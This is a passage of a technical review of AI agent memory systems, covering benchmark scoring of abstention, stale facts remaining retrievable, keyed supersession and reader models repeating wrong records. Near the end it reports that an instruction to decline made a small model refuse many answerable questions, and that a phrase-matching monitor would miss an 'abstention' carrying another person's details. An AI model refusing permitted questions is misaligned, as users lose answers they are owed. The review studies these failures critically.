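Which of these gets credit depends on the reference answer. Liu and colleagues score each answer by F1, which measures its word overlap with the reference. A refusal would score well if the reference were "not mentioned", but if someone filled the empty field with the trap answer, the error that the question is meant to expose would score well instead. Readers therefore can't interpret an adversarial F1 score without knowing which reference answers were used.

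Some researchers report one score for the whole benchmark. In *SpeakerMem-R1*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) report 70.85 percent on all 1,986 questions, or about 1,407 correct answers. The system's accuracy on the 1,540 non-adversarial questions could therefore be anywhere from 62 percent, if it got all 446 adversarial questions right, to 91 percent, if it got them all wrong. *ENGRAM* scored 77.55 percent without the adversarial questions, which is within that range, so these scores don't show which system answers ordinary questions better.

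Even the category names vary between papers. Tanguturi describes the 282 questions in category 1 as single-hop, meaning that one stored fact is enough to answer each. The percentages in Zheng and McKee's paper imply that these questions are multi-hop and that the single-hop category has 841 questions.

### LongMemEval's abstention questions

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. In the version Patel and Patel used, each history is about 115,000 tokens long. Thirty of the questions test abstention. Wu, Wang and colleagues made these by changing answerable questions so that the history does not contain the answer.

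In one history, the user has been collecting vintage cameras for three months. The abstention question is how long the user has been collecting vintage films. A check on people's names can't catch the wrong answer, "three months", because the user is the same person. The system has to distinguish films from cameras even though the rest of the wording matches.

Where LoCoMo has an empty field, each of these questions has a reference answer that explains what is missing. A language model judges the responses and accepts one that says the information is incomplete or points out that the user mentioned something else. A system can therefore get credit for mentioning the cameras, as long as it doesn't give "three months" as the answer.

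Thirty questions are too few to distinguish systems with similar scores. A system that gets 27 right scores 90 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 97 percent. The questions also have little effect on the overall score, since a system that invented answers to all thirty could still get 94 percent.

Tanguturi objects that *LongMemEval* doesn't really test a memory system, because a model with a large enough context window can read the whole history at once. This matters for abstention, because a model that reads everything can in principle confirm that vintage films never came up, which a reader model can't do from the retrieved records alone.

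### MemFail's questions about other people

The Persona-Retrieval task in *MemFail* consists of 100 short essays, each about one named person, with three questions per essay. A language model wrote the essays, which are 10 to 15 sentences long and contain at least four or five unusual details. Each question had an even chance of being direct or misleading. Direct questions are about the person in the essay. Misleading questions give another name, and the reference answer is that the system has no information about that person.

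One essay mentions that Yuki Tanaka's studio has a single anglepoise lamp. A misleading question paired with this essay is "What kind of lamp does Clara Schmidt prefer for detailed work?" Other misleading questions are much less likely to draw a false answer. For example, "Do you know anything about Noah Brooks?" doesn't refer to any detail in the essay, so there is no obvious fact to misattribute.

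Garg and colleagues also tried to keep direct questions from giving away the answer. Their instructions rule out asking which apple dessert would not make Maya itch, because the question reveals her allergy. The acceptable version is which dessert to make for Maya, so the system has to recall the allergy itself.

Of the 300 questions, 157 (52.3 percent) are misleading. Most of the errors that Garg and colleagues describe are lost details. Three systems compress the essays too much, and Mem0 never stores some details. Garg and colleagues describe the errors for both kinds of question together, so their account doesn't show how often a system answered from the wrong person's essay.

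The misleading questions may also name people who are in the essays, in which case they would not test what they seem to. In the code repository, Garg and colleagues describe them as questions about "unknown people", but the names come from the same list of 30 as the names in the essays. With 100 essays, each name belongs to more than three on average. If each name was equally likely to be drawn and, as the grading instructions suggest, all the essays went into one store, a person named in a misleading question would have only about a 3 percent chance of being absent from it.

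So Clara Schmidt probably has her own essay, and perhaps several that describe different lives. The lamp question would then be about an attribute never mentioned, or it might even have a stored answer. The question about Noah Brooks would often have a stored answer, since almost any fact about him answers it. Direct questions have a similar problem, because the store may contain several people called Yuki Tanaka with different habits. This resembles the case of the two Alexes, although the task wasn't designed to test it.

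The grading is also more lenient than the reference answers suggest. The language model that judges the responses accepts a request for clarification or an answer from common knowledge, as long as the answer uses no details from the essay paired with the question. "A bright desk lamp is usually best" would therefore pass as a correct abstention.

For these questions, the judge is given only that one essay, not the rest of the store or the records that the search returned. If a system answered the lamp question with a detail from a third person's essay, the judge could not directly tell that the detail was misattributed. It might still mark the answer wrong for not abstaining, but its instructions focus on details from the one essay. A high score on the misleading questions would therefore mainly show that a system rarely attaches that essay's facts to the wrong name, and would be weaker evidence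 about false recall from the other 99 essays.

### A system that always refuses

A program that answers every question with "I have no record of that" gets 100 percent on unanswerable questions and 0 percent on the rest. Its overall score depends only on how many unanswerable questions the test contains. If that share is p, and a system is right on a share a of answerable questions and a share r of unanswerable ones, then its overall score is

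(1 − p) · a + p · r

The program that always refuses has a = 0 and r = 1, so it scores p. A system that never refuses but correctly answers every question that has a stored answer scores 1 − p.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Suppose System A gets 80 percent of answerable questions right but refuses only 10 percent of unanswerable ones. System B refuses more often, so it gets 70 percent of answerable questions right and refuses 80 percent of unanswerable ones. The table applies the formula to each test's mix of questions, counting a refusal as the right response to all of LoCoMo's adversarial questions.

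| Test | Unanswerable questions | Always refuses | Never refuses, otherwise perfect | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo without the adversarial category | 0 of 1,540 | 0% | 100% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| *LongMemEval* | 30 of 500 | 6.0% | 94.0% | 75.8% | 70.6% |
| LoCoMo, all questions | 446 of 1,986 | 22.5% | 77.5% | 64.3% | 72.2% |
| *MemFail*, persona task | 157 of 300 | 52.3% | 47.7% | 43.4% | 75.2% |

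System A wins on the first two tests and System B on the other two, although neither system's behaviour changes. The ranking flips when one question in eight is unanswerable. On the persona task, System A does worse than the program that always refuses. Anyone who drops LoCoMo's adversarial category will prefer System A, even though it makes up answers to nine out of ten questions it should refuse.

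Averaging the two rates with equal weight removes the effect of the mix. The program that always refuses and the perfect answerer that never refuses then both score 50 percent, while System A scores 45 and System B 75. But equal weights suit an agent only if both kinds of error matter equally to its users. Reporting the two rates separately is more useful, because a developer who knows roughly how often users ask for things that were never stored can then calculate the overall score for that share.

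The rate of correct answers on answerable questions also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from needless refusals, since both count as zero. If a user asks when Alex Chen's standup is and the system says "I have no record of that," she will check the calendar, but if it wrongly says "9:30," she will show up at the wrong time. Two systems that each get 70 percent right can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. Chen and colleagues' *HaluMem* shows this difference by counting wrong answers and omissions separately.

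## How outdated facts stay retrievable

When Alex Chen's standup moves from 9:30 to 10:45, the store ends up with two records about it, and both match any question about the time. Unlike the answers about Nora Brooks or Maria's blood type, the correct answer is in the store, but similarity scores are almost no help in identifying which record is current.

### Why the two times score alike

In a keyword search for "When is Alex Chen's standup?", records 1 and 2 both score 2.08 with length normalization off. Turning it on, with the constants that Deng and Sinchaisri use, ranks the old time above the new one, 2.18 to 1.99, because record 2, which gives the new time, is longer by the word "moved".

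Including the time in the question would distinguish the two records, but the user can't do that because the time is what she wants to know. Adding "now" doesn't help a keyword search either, because neither record contains the word.

In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured the problem on real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. For 468 such facts, embedding search ranked an outdated value first for 53.0 percent of questions and the current value first for 46.4 percent. BM25 did worse, with an outdated value first for 59.2 percent and the current value first for 40.0 percent. The facts had about two values each, so embedding search did roughly as well as picking one at random.

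Sorting by date can put the current value first, but it doesn't remove the old one from the results. When Murshed took the two most similar records and put the newer one first, the current value came first for 92.5 percent of questions, but the reader model could still use the old value.

Another idea is to catch the change when the new record arrives, by replacing any stored record that is similar enough to it. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on 98 labelled pairs of statements. The average cosine similarity was 0.80 for paraphrases and 0.81 for contradictions. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" is a smaller edit than rephrasing the sentence, so a revision can be more similar to the original than a paraphrase is.

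With only 32 restatements and 22 contradictions, the difference between the averages means little. The overlap matters more, since both groups ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0. Even at the best cut-off, 0.98, only 10 of the 15 pairs above it were restatements, so a rule that discarded new records above that cut-off as repeats would be wrong a third of the time.

### Keyed supersession

Keyed supersession avoids the comparison of wordings by giving each slot an explicit label, called a key. Databases have used the principle since at least the 1990s. For Alex Chen's standup, it works as follows:

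1. In March, the software extracts a key (Alex Chen, standup time) and a value (9:30) from record 1.
2. It finds no active record with that key, so it makes record 1 active with no end date.
3. In April, it extracts the same key from record 2, with the value 10:45.
4. The values differ, so it ends record 1's active period and starts record 2's in a single step. If the values had matched, it would have counted record 2 as a repeat.
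5. When a question arrives, it searches only active records.

| Record | Key | Value | Active from | Active until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alex Chen, standup time | 9:30 | March | April |
| 2 | Alex Chen, standup time | 10:45 | April | No end date |

Record 1 stays in the store as history, but it no longer competes with record 2, however similar their embeddings are.

Deng and Sinchaisri prove that this rule leaves at most one active value per key. Their proof takes the updates in order and shows that if a key has at most one active value before an update, the update closes that value and opens one new one, leaving only one. The software must apply updates to a key one at a time and must not let a search read a half-finished update.

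The rule guarantees exactly one active value, but that value can be wrong. If Alex's March message reaches the store after the April one, perhaps because a phone was offline, the rule closes 10:45 and makes the outdated 9:30 active.

The rule also assumes that a slot has one value at a time. If Maria Lopez turns out to be allergic to penicillin as well, storing that under the key "Maria Lopez, allergy" would retire the shellfish record, even though it is still true. In a test by Murshed that included facts with several valid values at once, keeping one value per slot preserved 89.0 percent of them, while a search that kept everything and favoured recent records found 94.0 percent.

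### What correct keys achieve

Deng and Sinchaisri tested the rule on five synthetic message collections. Each collection contains 160 revision chains and 1,000 unrelated messages. A revision chain is a series of messages about one slot, whose value changes zero to four times. The requests, 1,200 in all, are unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". Two stores received the same extracted facts, but one ignored the keys.

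Without keys, 70.3 percent of prompts contained a superseded value, usually next to the current one. With correct keys, none of the 1,200 prompts did (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.5 percent).

A prompt counts as clean if it contains the current value, no superseded value, and no value belonging to someone else with the same name. The store with keys gave clean prompts for 87.7 percent of requests, and all its wrong values came from people with the same first name. The store without keys gave clean prompts for 24.7 percent of requests. Its rate was 79.4 percent for facts that had never changed, 23.3 percent after one change, and 4.7 percent after two.

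The benchmark exaggerates how often facts change, since 80 percent of its chains have at least one revision. When Deng and Sinchaisri reweighted the results to represent a store where 70 percent of facts never change, the store without keys rose to 60.3 percent and the store with keys stayed at 87.7 percent.

The choice of search method made no difference to staleness. Keyword, embedding and combined searches returned no superseded values when they covered only active records. When they covered all records and received the participant's name, they put a superseded value into 78 to 80 percent of prompts.

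### What wrong keys cost

A system can assign the wrong key in two ways. In a missed merge, it gives two values of the same slot different keys, so the old value stays active beside the new one. In a false merge, it gives a message the key of another slot, which can retire a value that is still current. Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately introduced both errors.

| Key errors | Clean prompts | Superseded value in prompt | Current value no longer active |
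|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% missed merges | 79.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 20% missed merges | 57.9% | 37.0% | 0% |
| 5% false merges | 79.5% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| 20% false merges | 55.3% | 19.3% | 22.5% |

False merges also expose old values, because a misfiled revision never closes the old value in its own slot. The two errors reduce clean prompts by about the same amount, but after a missed merge, the reader model usually has both times and may choose correctly. After a false merge, the search may not return the right time, and nothing in the prompt shows that it ever existed.

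A key that is too broad systematically merges separate facts. When one person had two regular meetings, a standup and a sync, and the key didn't distinguish them, the search found the current value for only half the requests. Late messages also cause errors. When 30 percent of the chains arrived out of order, the share of clean prompts fell to 74.7 percent, and ordering updates by the time stated in each message fully restored it.

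Language models can assign keys to messages phrased in many different ways, but in one test they produced clean prompts less often than a fixed extraction rule. Deng and Sinchaisri had a model reword the messages, then compared the rule with four language models. The language models gave the correct key to 98.0 to 99.6 percent of messages, against 80.7 percent for the rule. However, they produced clean prompts for only 56.0 to 64.4 percent of requests, against 78.1 percent for the rule.

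The rule left 245 of 1,268 messages without a key but never chose a wrong one. The models skipped only 5 to 25 messages but filed 13 to 93 under the wrong slot of the right person or project, often treating a room as a meeting time. Deng and Sinchaisri conclude that precision matters more here than catching every revision.

Misfiled messages explain only part of the gap. The best model misfiled 13 messages, but 27.5 percent of requests lost their current value, compared with 4.7 percent under the rule. A misfiled message can remove at most two current values, the one it replaces and its own if a later message closes it. No chain had more than two requests, so 13 misfiled messages could affect at most 52 of the 720 requests, or about 7 percent. The model-based version seems to have lost values in some other way too.

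Ordinary conversation is much harder, because nobody supplies a list of slots. Deng and Sinchaisri tried several methods on 32 questions from *LongMemEval* about facts that users had updated. The best method matched the old statement to the new one for only two questions (6.2 percent). In one run, a model assigned 1,025 different keys to 1,198 messages, so it rarely reused a key when the same subject came up again. When the model was shown the existing keys, the share of keys that joined messages from unrelated questions rose from 4.2 to 29.4 percent. The sample is small, but with so few matches, supersession was almost certainly rare.

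A key can fail to match when a later statement writes the same name differently. Murshed replaced full names in later statements with short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The share of questions for which a system using exact name matching ranked the current value first fell from 97.2 to 16.9 percent. Approximate name matching reached 71.4 percent, or 83.1 percent when the system also applied it to the name in the question. Perfect keys with an ordinary embedding search reached 82.7 percent, so standard name-matching methods could recover most of the loss. However, these short forms were produced mechanically, and conversations also contain nicknames and pronouns.

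### Systems that retire a fact and return it anyway

Correctly marking an old value as invalid helps only if the search uses the mark. Murshed ran several memory systems on 150 of the changing facts. One, Graphiti, correctly marked the old value as invalid for 157 of 179 changes, but its default search did not use the marks. It put the current value first for 34.7 percent of questions, fewer than a plain embedding search did. Ranking valid records first raised this to 83.3 percent.

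An older release of Mem0 compared each new memory with existing ones and could update them, but release 2.0.11 adds memories without making this comparison.

ERASE, a published method that Murshed reimplemented, has a language model check the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and keep, rewrite or delete them. With the larger of two models, search ranked the current value first for 95.3 percent of questions. The smaller model also deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3 percent of facts, search returned no version.

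### Changes that nobody states

Keys can match two statements about the same slot, but people often reveal a change by talking about something else. If a user mentions that Alex Chen has left the company, the standup time no longer applies, even though the message doesn't mention the standup. The new record gets a key such as "Alex Chen, employer", so it doesn't match record 2, which stays active.

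In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which a user's new statement makes an old one outdated. In half of them, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who said they lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

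They tested each scenario with three prompts. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request that depends on the new situation, such as a commute plan for the week. The table compares the best plain language model, which read the conversation directly, with CUPMEM, a memory system Chao and colleagues designed.

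| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on change | CUPMEM, same attribute | CUPMEM, knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, averaged 55.2 percent. Both statements were in its context, so a failed search can't explain its errors. CUPMEM averaged 68.0 percent using GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model that scored 8.7 percent on its own.

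When a message arrives, CUPMEM identifies which other parts of the user's life it might affect, then has a language model decide whether each old record about those parts is still current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. This mostly helps with questions that mention the old fact. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM did much worse than Gemini.

Other memory systems rarely identified the old records that new information had made outdated. LightMem recalled three records when new information arrived, and the relevant old record was among them in 60.5 percent of cases. But it classified only 3.3 percent of these relevant records as needing an update.

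The right update isn't always clear. A broken leg interrupts a cycling habit but may not end it, so closing the record permanently would create a new error once the leg heals. Some of the benchmark's inferences are also debatable. In one example, a scorpion in a user's boot and relentless dry heat are supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might just be travelling. CUPMEM's "uncertain" status suits such cases better than a rule that marks every record as either current or superseded.

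### Scoring the use of old values

Most memory tests give credit when the right information appears in the answer, even if an outdated value appears beside it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced Memora, a benchmark that penalises outdated values in answers. It simulates weeks to months of conversations for ten invented users. Over three months, each user's memory goes through about 1,170 operations on average, of which 18 percent are updates and 19 percent are deletions.

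Each question has a list of items that the answer must include and a list of outdated items that it must leave out. The score is

FAMA = max(0, P − λ · (1 − A))

where P is the share of required items that the answer includes and A is the share of outdated items that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the number of items on both lists. For the standup question, with one item on each list, λ is 0.5. "10:45" scores 1, "9:30" scores 0, and an answer that gives both times as current scores 0.5.

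The penalty for including an outdated item shrinks as the question gets broader. If an answer to a request for a weekly plan includes all nine required items and one outdated one, it still scores 0.9, even if the outdated item is a meeting time that causes the user to miss the meeting. Uddin and colleagues found that four language models and six memory systems often reused invalid memories, and that the memory systems improved results only marginally.

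### MemStrata and TOKI

Two systems from 2026 build on keyed supersession. MemStrata, Yadav's commercial system, keeps the decision to supersede a fact as simple as possible. TOKI (Wang, 2026) treats a contradiction as a conflict between two database writes and offers several ways to settle it.

| | MemStrata | TOKI |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Same subject and relation, different value | The same, if both values are valid at the same time |
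| Winner | The newer value | The newest, the best supported, the one an outside source confirms, or the one a policy selects |
| Language model in the decision | Only for text that doesn't fit the subject-relation-value form | Allowed, if the system logs its verdict |
| Losing value | Retired and kept | Kept in a separate audit row |

TOKI's log of earlier verdicts matters because a language model may choose a different winner if asked again. Without the log, rebuilding the memory from the same messages could produce different contents.

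Yadav tested MemStrata on four sets of 20 to 30 changes to software projects, such as new function names and settings. MemStrata answered 95 to 100 percent of questions correctly, compared with 20 to 47 percent for ordinary retrieval. Much of the gap was because the reader model often declined to answer when given two values. When Yadav required an answer, the model using embedding search gave the right value for 63 to 85 percent of questions and the outdated one for 15 to 40 percent. With MemStrata, 0 to 3 percent of answers were outdated.

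In these tests, the old and new statements differ only in the value, so the reader model cannot use clues in the wording, such as "moved" in record 2. When Yadav removed an explicit "outdated" label from an earlier test, the accuracy of two comparison systems fell by 14 and 18 percentage points.

But the uniform wording also makes keys easy to extract. MemStrata's extraction worked for about 97 percent of these changes and about 44 percent of changes in messier text, which Yadav left out of the main results. A follow-up, *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026), takes its changes from real bug fixes but excludes fixes that change several values. Its results therefore can't show how well the rule works on messier changes.

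Wang's results are mostly proofs of which errors each rule for settling contradictions can exclude. On 1,444 answerable LoCoMo questions, removing TOKI's structured memory lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points. Wang considers the comparison with other memory systems too weak to support a claim that TOKI is better.

MemStrata's "newest wins" rule is risky when the newest statement is unreliable. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) argues that a fact confirmed in many conversations should be harder to overwrite than one mentioned once. If Alex has confirmed 10:45 five times and someone else says "I think it's at 11", TOKI's rule for the best-supported value could keep 10:45, while MemStrata would replace it with 11.

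### When removing old facts does harm

In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested the effect of leaving facts out of the prompt when a system has labelled them outdated. With perfect labels, this raised the accuracy of three language models by 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points over a prompt that contained every fact without labels. With half the labels replaced at random, it lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points. The benefit disappeared when the share of correct labels fell to between 67 and 76 percent, depending on the model.

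Random errors are unlikely to resemble those of a real system, so Vinayaka also tested the two kinds of error separately with one of the models. When the system wrongly kept 20 percent of outdated facts, filtering still improved accuracy by 18.0 points. When it wrongly dropped current facts at the same rate, the improvement was only 4.7 points. At 40 percent, filtering still gained 10.7 points with wrongly kept facts but lost 3.3 points with wrongly dropped ones. Wrong deletions reduce accuracy more because they leave only the old time in the prompt, without the current time needed to answer.

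Keeping every fact and labelling it as current or outdated reduced accuracy by 11.8 points when 61 percent of the labels were correct, about as much as dropping facts did. The wrong labels led the model to wrong answers. Vinayaka recommends removing facts only after testing how often the system drops ones it needs, and otherwise keeping everything without labels.

These results come mainly from a synthetic benchmark. On 100 new questions from a published benchmark, dropping outdated facts improved accuracy by 3 points (confidence interval −1 to +8), which is only weak evidence that it helps.

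Keeping every record can be worse than having no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that remembers which tool works for each kind of task, then changed which tool was right without telling the agent. After the change, an agent that kept every record succeeded on 21.0 percent of tasks, compared with 30.9 percent for an agent with no memory and 95.0 percent for their own system, TEPA.

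The agents in this test were simple scripts that follow retrieved records. A language model might stop using a record that keeps failing, so the figures show how much old records can harm an agent that follows them, but not how often real agents follow them.

A system that let the newest record win also scored 21.0 percent. It saved only successful attempts, and the outdated tool kept failing, so there was no new record to replace the old one. TEPA counts failures as well. It estimates a record's reliability as

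(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

where s is the number of observations that support the record and f the number that contradict it. TEPA retires the record if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own, this would be slow for a well-established record, since one with 20 successes would need 49 failures. TEPA therefore also retires a record when its recent success rate falls below 34 percent, once it has at least three results to judge by.

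TEPA's advantage over the "newest wins" system depends on having to infer that a fact has changed. In a test where the new facts were stated outright and a language model answered the questions, both systems scored 89.0 percent, while a system that kept everything scored 58.3 percent. In a third test, on changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tests new records before relying on them scored 91.0 percent overall, no better than a system with no memory.

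### Questions about the past

A superseded value is sometimes the right answer. If the user asks "When was Alex Chen's standup in March?", the answer is 9:30, but a search limited to active records returns only 10:45. The reader model may then answer 10:45, a false memory caused by supersession.

The closed interval lets the system avoid this. For a question about March, it can search for records valid in March instead of records active now, but it first has to recognise that the question is about the past. Vinayaka's filter kept old facts for such questions, but the benchmark supplied each question's type. A real user might ask "When was Alex's standup again?" and mean the next one.

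Some questions depend on when a fact was true, and others on when the agent believed it. Suppose that on 1 April Alex moved the standup from 9:30 to 10:45, but the agent learned of the change on 3 April, after booking a room for 9:30 on 2 April. The user needs the actual time, 10:45, to know when people met on 2 April, and the time in the agent's memory, 9:30, to understand the booking. TOKI stores both the period when a fact was valid and the period when the system held it, so it can answer either question. MemStrata keeps similar dates, but Yadav did not test questions about the past.

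A fact can also change back. If the standup returns to 9:30 in June and the message repeats record 1 word for word, a system that discards exact duplicates may ignore the message and keep 10:45. Vinayaka observed this in a rule-based system. MemStrata also drops exact repeats before it checks keys, so it would make the same mistake if its duplicate check includes retired records.

These uses are a reason to retire old values instead of overwriting them, especially for work such as audits, where the history is the record. But retiring a fact doesn't satisfy a request to forget it. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that a retired fact remains in the store, so a user who wants it erased needs a separate deletion process that also removes anything derived from it.

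### When to check the source

An update rule can't help if the change never reaches the store. For example, if Alex moves the standup in the shared calendar and tells nobody, the agent can only find out by checking the calendar.

Checking makes sense when the expected cost of acting on an outdated value is higher than the cost of the check. If p is the probability that the value has changed, L the loss from acting on the old one and c the cost of checking, the agent should check when p · L > c. This assumes that the source is correct. If a slot changes at random about once every m months, the probability that it has changed after t months is

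p = 1 − e^(−t/m)

Suppose standup times change every six months on average, and the record is two months old. There is about a 28 percent chance that the time has changed. If booking the wrong slot wastes 20 minutes, the expected loss is nearly 6 minutes. A calendar lookup takes seconds, so the agent should do it before booking. Interrupting Alex for five minutes would barely be worthwhile. If the user only wants a rough idea of the day, the agent can give the stored time with its date, without checking.

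Checking matters most before actions that are hard to undo. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that deliberately outdated records significantly harmed tool-using agents with one of the memory designs it tested. In Wang's example, a patient's recorded medication changes from penicillin to amoxicillin, and one of TOKI's rules makes the system wait for a clinician to confirm which record is right. The same rule would suit an agent that finds two active values for one slot, or news that might have changed a fact indirectly.

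When there is no calendar or clinician to consult, the agent can sometimes test the record directly. Before relying on a new record, the trial version of TEPA tries it on three tasks: one where it should help, one where it might do harm, and one it should not affect. This is practical for a claim like "this tool reads CSV files", but not for a meeting time.

Checking a fact against a saved copy can repeat the original error. Deng and Sinchaisri tested search results that a background process had prepared before the latest change to the requested fact. For facts that had been revised at least once, every prompt with these results contained the outdated value. An agent that checks Alex's calendar should therefore read the live calendar, not a version saved that morning, and store the confirmed time with the date of the check.

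## What the answering model does with a wrong record

A wrong record becomes a hallucinated recall only if the reader model uses it. Suppose a share e of prompts contains a wrong value, and the model repeats that value in a share c of those prompts. The share of answers that go wrong this way is e · c. The search and the update rules determine e, while c depends more on the reader model and also heavily on what else is in the prompt.

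### When the right value is missing

Deng and Sinchaisri measured both shares by giving search results to two small open models, with 7 billion (7B) and 3 billion (3B) parameters, and having them complete 240 of the benchmark's unfinished messages. When the store never retired old values, 154 of the prompts contained a superseded value. The 7B model repeated a superseded value in 45 of those cases and the 3B model in 67, so c was 29 percent for the 7B model and 44 percent for the 3B model.

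They also tested other sources of wrong values. The table gives the results for the 7B model.

| Source of the wrong value | Right value also in the prompt? | Prompts with a wrong value (e) | Completions that repeat it (e · c) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person with the same first name | Always | 12.5% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Wrong keys on some messages | Usually | 18.3% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Old values never retired | Usually | 64.2% | 18.8% | 29% |
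| Messages that arrived out of order | Often not | 13.3% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Same first name, and no stored answer | Never | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

When the prompt contained both the right and the wrong value, the model usually chose the right one. When a late message had wrongly restored an old value, the prompt often contained only that value, and in those cases the model always repeated it.

The last row comes from a separate set of requests about people who share a first name. A third of these requests had no stored answer. For the rest, a filter had removed the other person's value from the prompt. The 7B model gave someone else's value for every request without a stored answer, and the 3B model did so for about 92 percent of them. The question about Alex Moreno's standup also has no stored answer. The only current standup time in the store is Alex Chen's, so the prompt contains no correct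 time for the model to give instead of 10:45.

The task probably made these errors more likely, since the models had to supply only the next words of the message and had no obvious way to decline. But they rarely made them without the records. When a gate withheld the records for requests with no stored answer, the 7B model never named a value, even with the same instructions.

### An outdated fact beside the current one

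A model can answer with an outdated value even when the current one is also in the prompt. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using a numbered list of facts in which later statements replace earlier ones about the same thing. The prompt explained this rule. For each of 74 questions, they wrote two prompts of four statements. The first contained the current statement and three that were unrelated to the question. In the second, they swapped one of the unrelated statements for the outdated one.

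With the first prompt, both models answered every question correctly. With the second, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model. All 50 wrong answers were the outdated value. The prompts were almost the same length, so length can't explain the drop.

The size of the drop may not carry over to personal memory, because the outdated statements were mostly true and the current ones invented. For example, the list first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then replaces him with Thomas Kyd. Without the list, Qwen2.5-7B gave the required answer to none of the 74 questions, but it gave the required answer to 19 of 26 questions about facts that the list never changed. Its training therefore favoured the outdated values. Training wouldn't favour an outdated value in the same way for a personal fact, such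 as Alex Chen's standup being at 9:30, because no model has learned it in training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the effect of an outdated value from that of a familiar one.

Deng and Sinchaisri avoided this problem by using invented values. Their 7B model repeated an outdated value in 29 percent of the prompts that contained one, compared with 55 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Familiarity may explain some of the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

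Telling the model to prefer the newest record helped little. Deng and Sinchaisri added this instruction to prompts built from a BM25 search over all records, all of them dated. Correct completions rose from 151 to 157 out of 240, and completions that gave only an outdated value fell from 61 to 56. Searching only active records gave 202 correct completions without the instruction.

How a record presents the old value may also matter. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared memory systems on the chats and emails of invented users. Storing the earlier value as a remark inside the current record led to 79 correct answers out of 81 on questions about past values, compared with 72 when the two values were stored as separate dated versions. A record in the first style would read "Alex Chen's standup is at 10:45, previously 9:30", so 9:30 would never appear without the current time. The systems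 also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

### The effect of retrieving more records

A larger k makes the search more likely to include the right record, but it also gives the reader model more text to choose from. Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens (about 4 statements) to 512 (about 34). Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 percent, even though the current statement was in every prompt.

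Most of the drop in correct answers came from questions with an outdated value, on which accuracy fell from 25.7 to 12.2 percent. Both versions of these facts were already in the prompt at the lowest limit, so the extra text seems to have made it harder to choose between them. On questions without an outdated value, accuracy fell from 100 to 88.5 percent. With a list about five times as long, the same increase in retrieved text lowered overall accuracy from 69 to 58 percent.

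Retrieving more records also brings in records about more people. In *MemFail*, Garg and colleagues raised k, the number of records retrieved, from 5 to 20, with GPT-5 mini as the reader model. On most tasks, the model rarely answered wrongly when it had the right record, and raising k did not noticeably change that. On misleading questions, however, as k grew, the model sometimes denied remembering the person and then based its answer on someone else's habits.

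Suppose an agent is asked about Nora Brooks's allergies, retrieves Maria's record instead, and replies, "I have no record of Nora Brooks's allergies, but you should avoid serving shellfish." A monitor that searches answers for phrases like "I don't remember" would count this as an abstention, even though the answer gives the user advice based on Maria's allergy. The whole answer has to be checked for the other person's details.

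A small k can leave out records the model needs. *MemFail* also includes questions that need several records, such as which hats to pack for a trip when the user has mentioned a fedora, beanies and a bucket hat in separate conversations. Performance on this task generally improved with a larger k. A question about a single slot, such as a meeting time, needs only one current record, so an agent that can recognise such questions has reason to use a smaller k for them.

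### Telling the model to decline

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Youwang Deng, 2026) reports the most favourable result for a simple instruction. The test used 50 invented users, each with a 30-turn conversation history and 12 questions about facts that the history either stated or deliberately left out. An embedding search returned five passages to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which was instructed to answer that the subject had not come up if the passages were not relevant. The model abstained on 99.0 percent of the questions about missing facts.

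It also correctly answered only 35.3 percent of the questions about facts that were in the history. Some of these losses may come from the search or from the scoring, which required an exact match with key words. But Youwang Deng mentions a length of 3,000 characters for the test's text. If each history is that long, five passages of 256 tokens would cover nearly all of it, so the search could have missed very little, and the instruction probably suppressed many correct answers.

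The questions about missing facts were also easy to decline. One example is whether the person has ever mentioned a peanut allergy. If the history never mentions allergies, the search returns passages about work or hobbies, which the model can identify as irrelevant. The wording also helps, because the question doesn't imply that the person mentioned an allergy, so "no" is a natural answer.

The question "What is Daniel Brooks allergic to?" is harder for two reasons. It assumes that Daniel has an allergy, and the search returns Maria's shellfish allergy, which is relevant in the ordinary sense. A model could follow the instruction exactly and still answer "shellfish", because the instruction only has it check whether the records are relevant, not whether they contain the answer.

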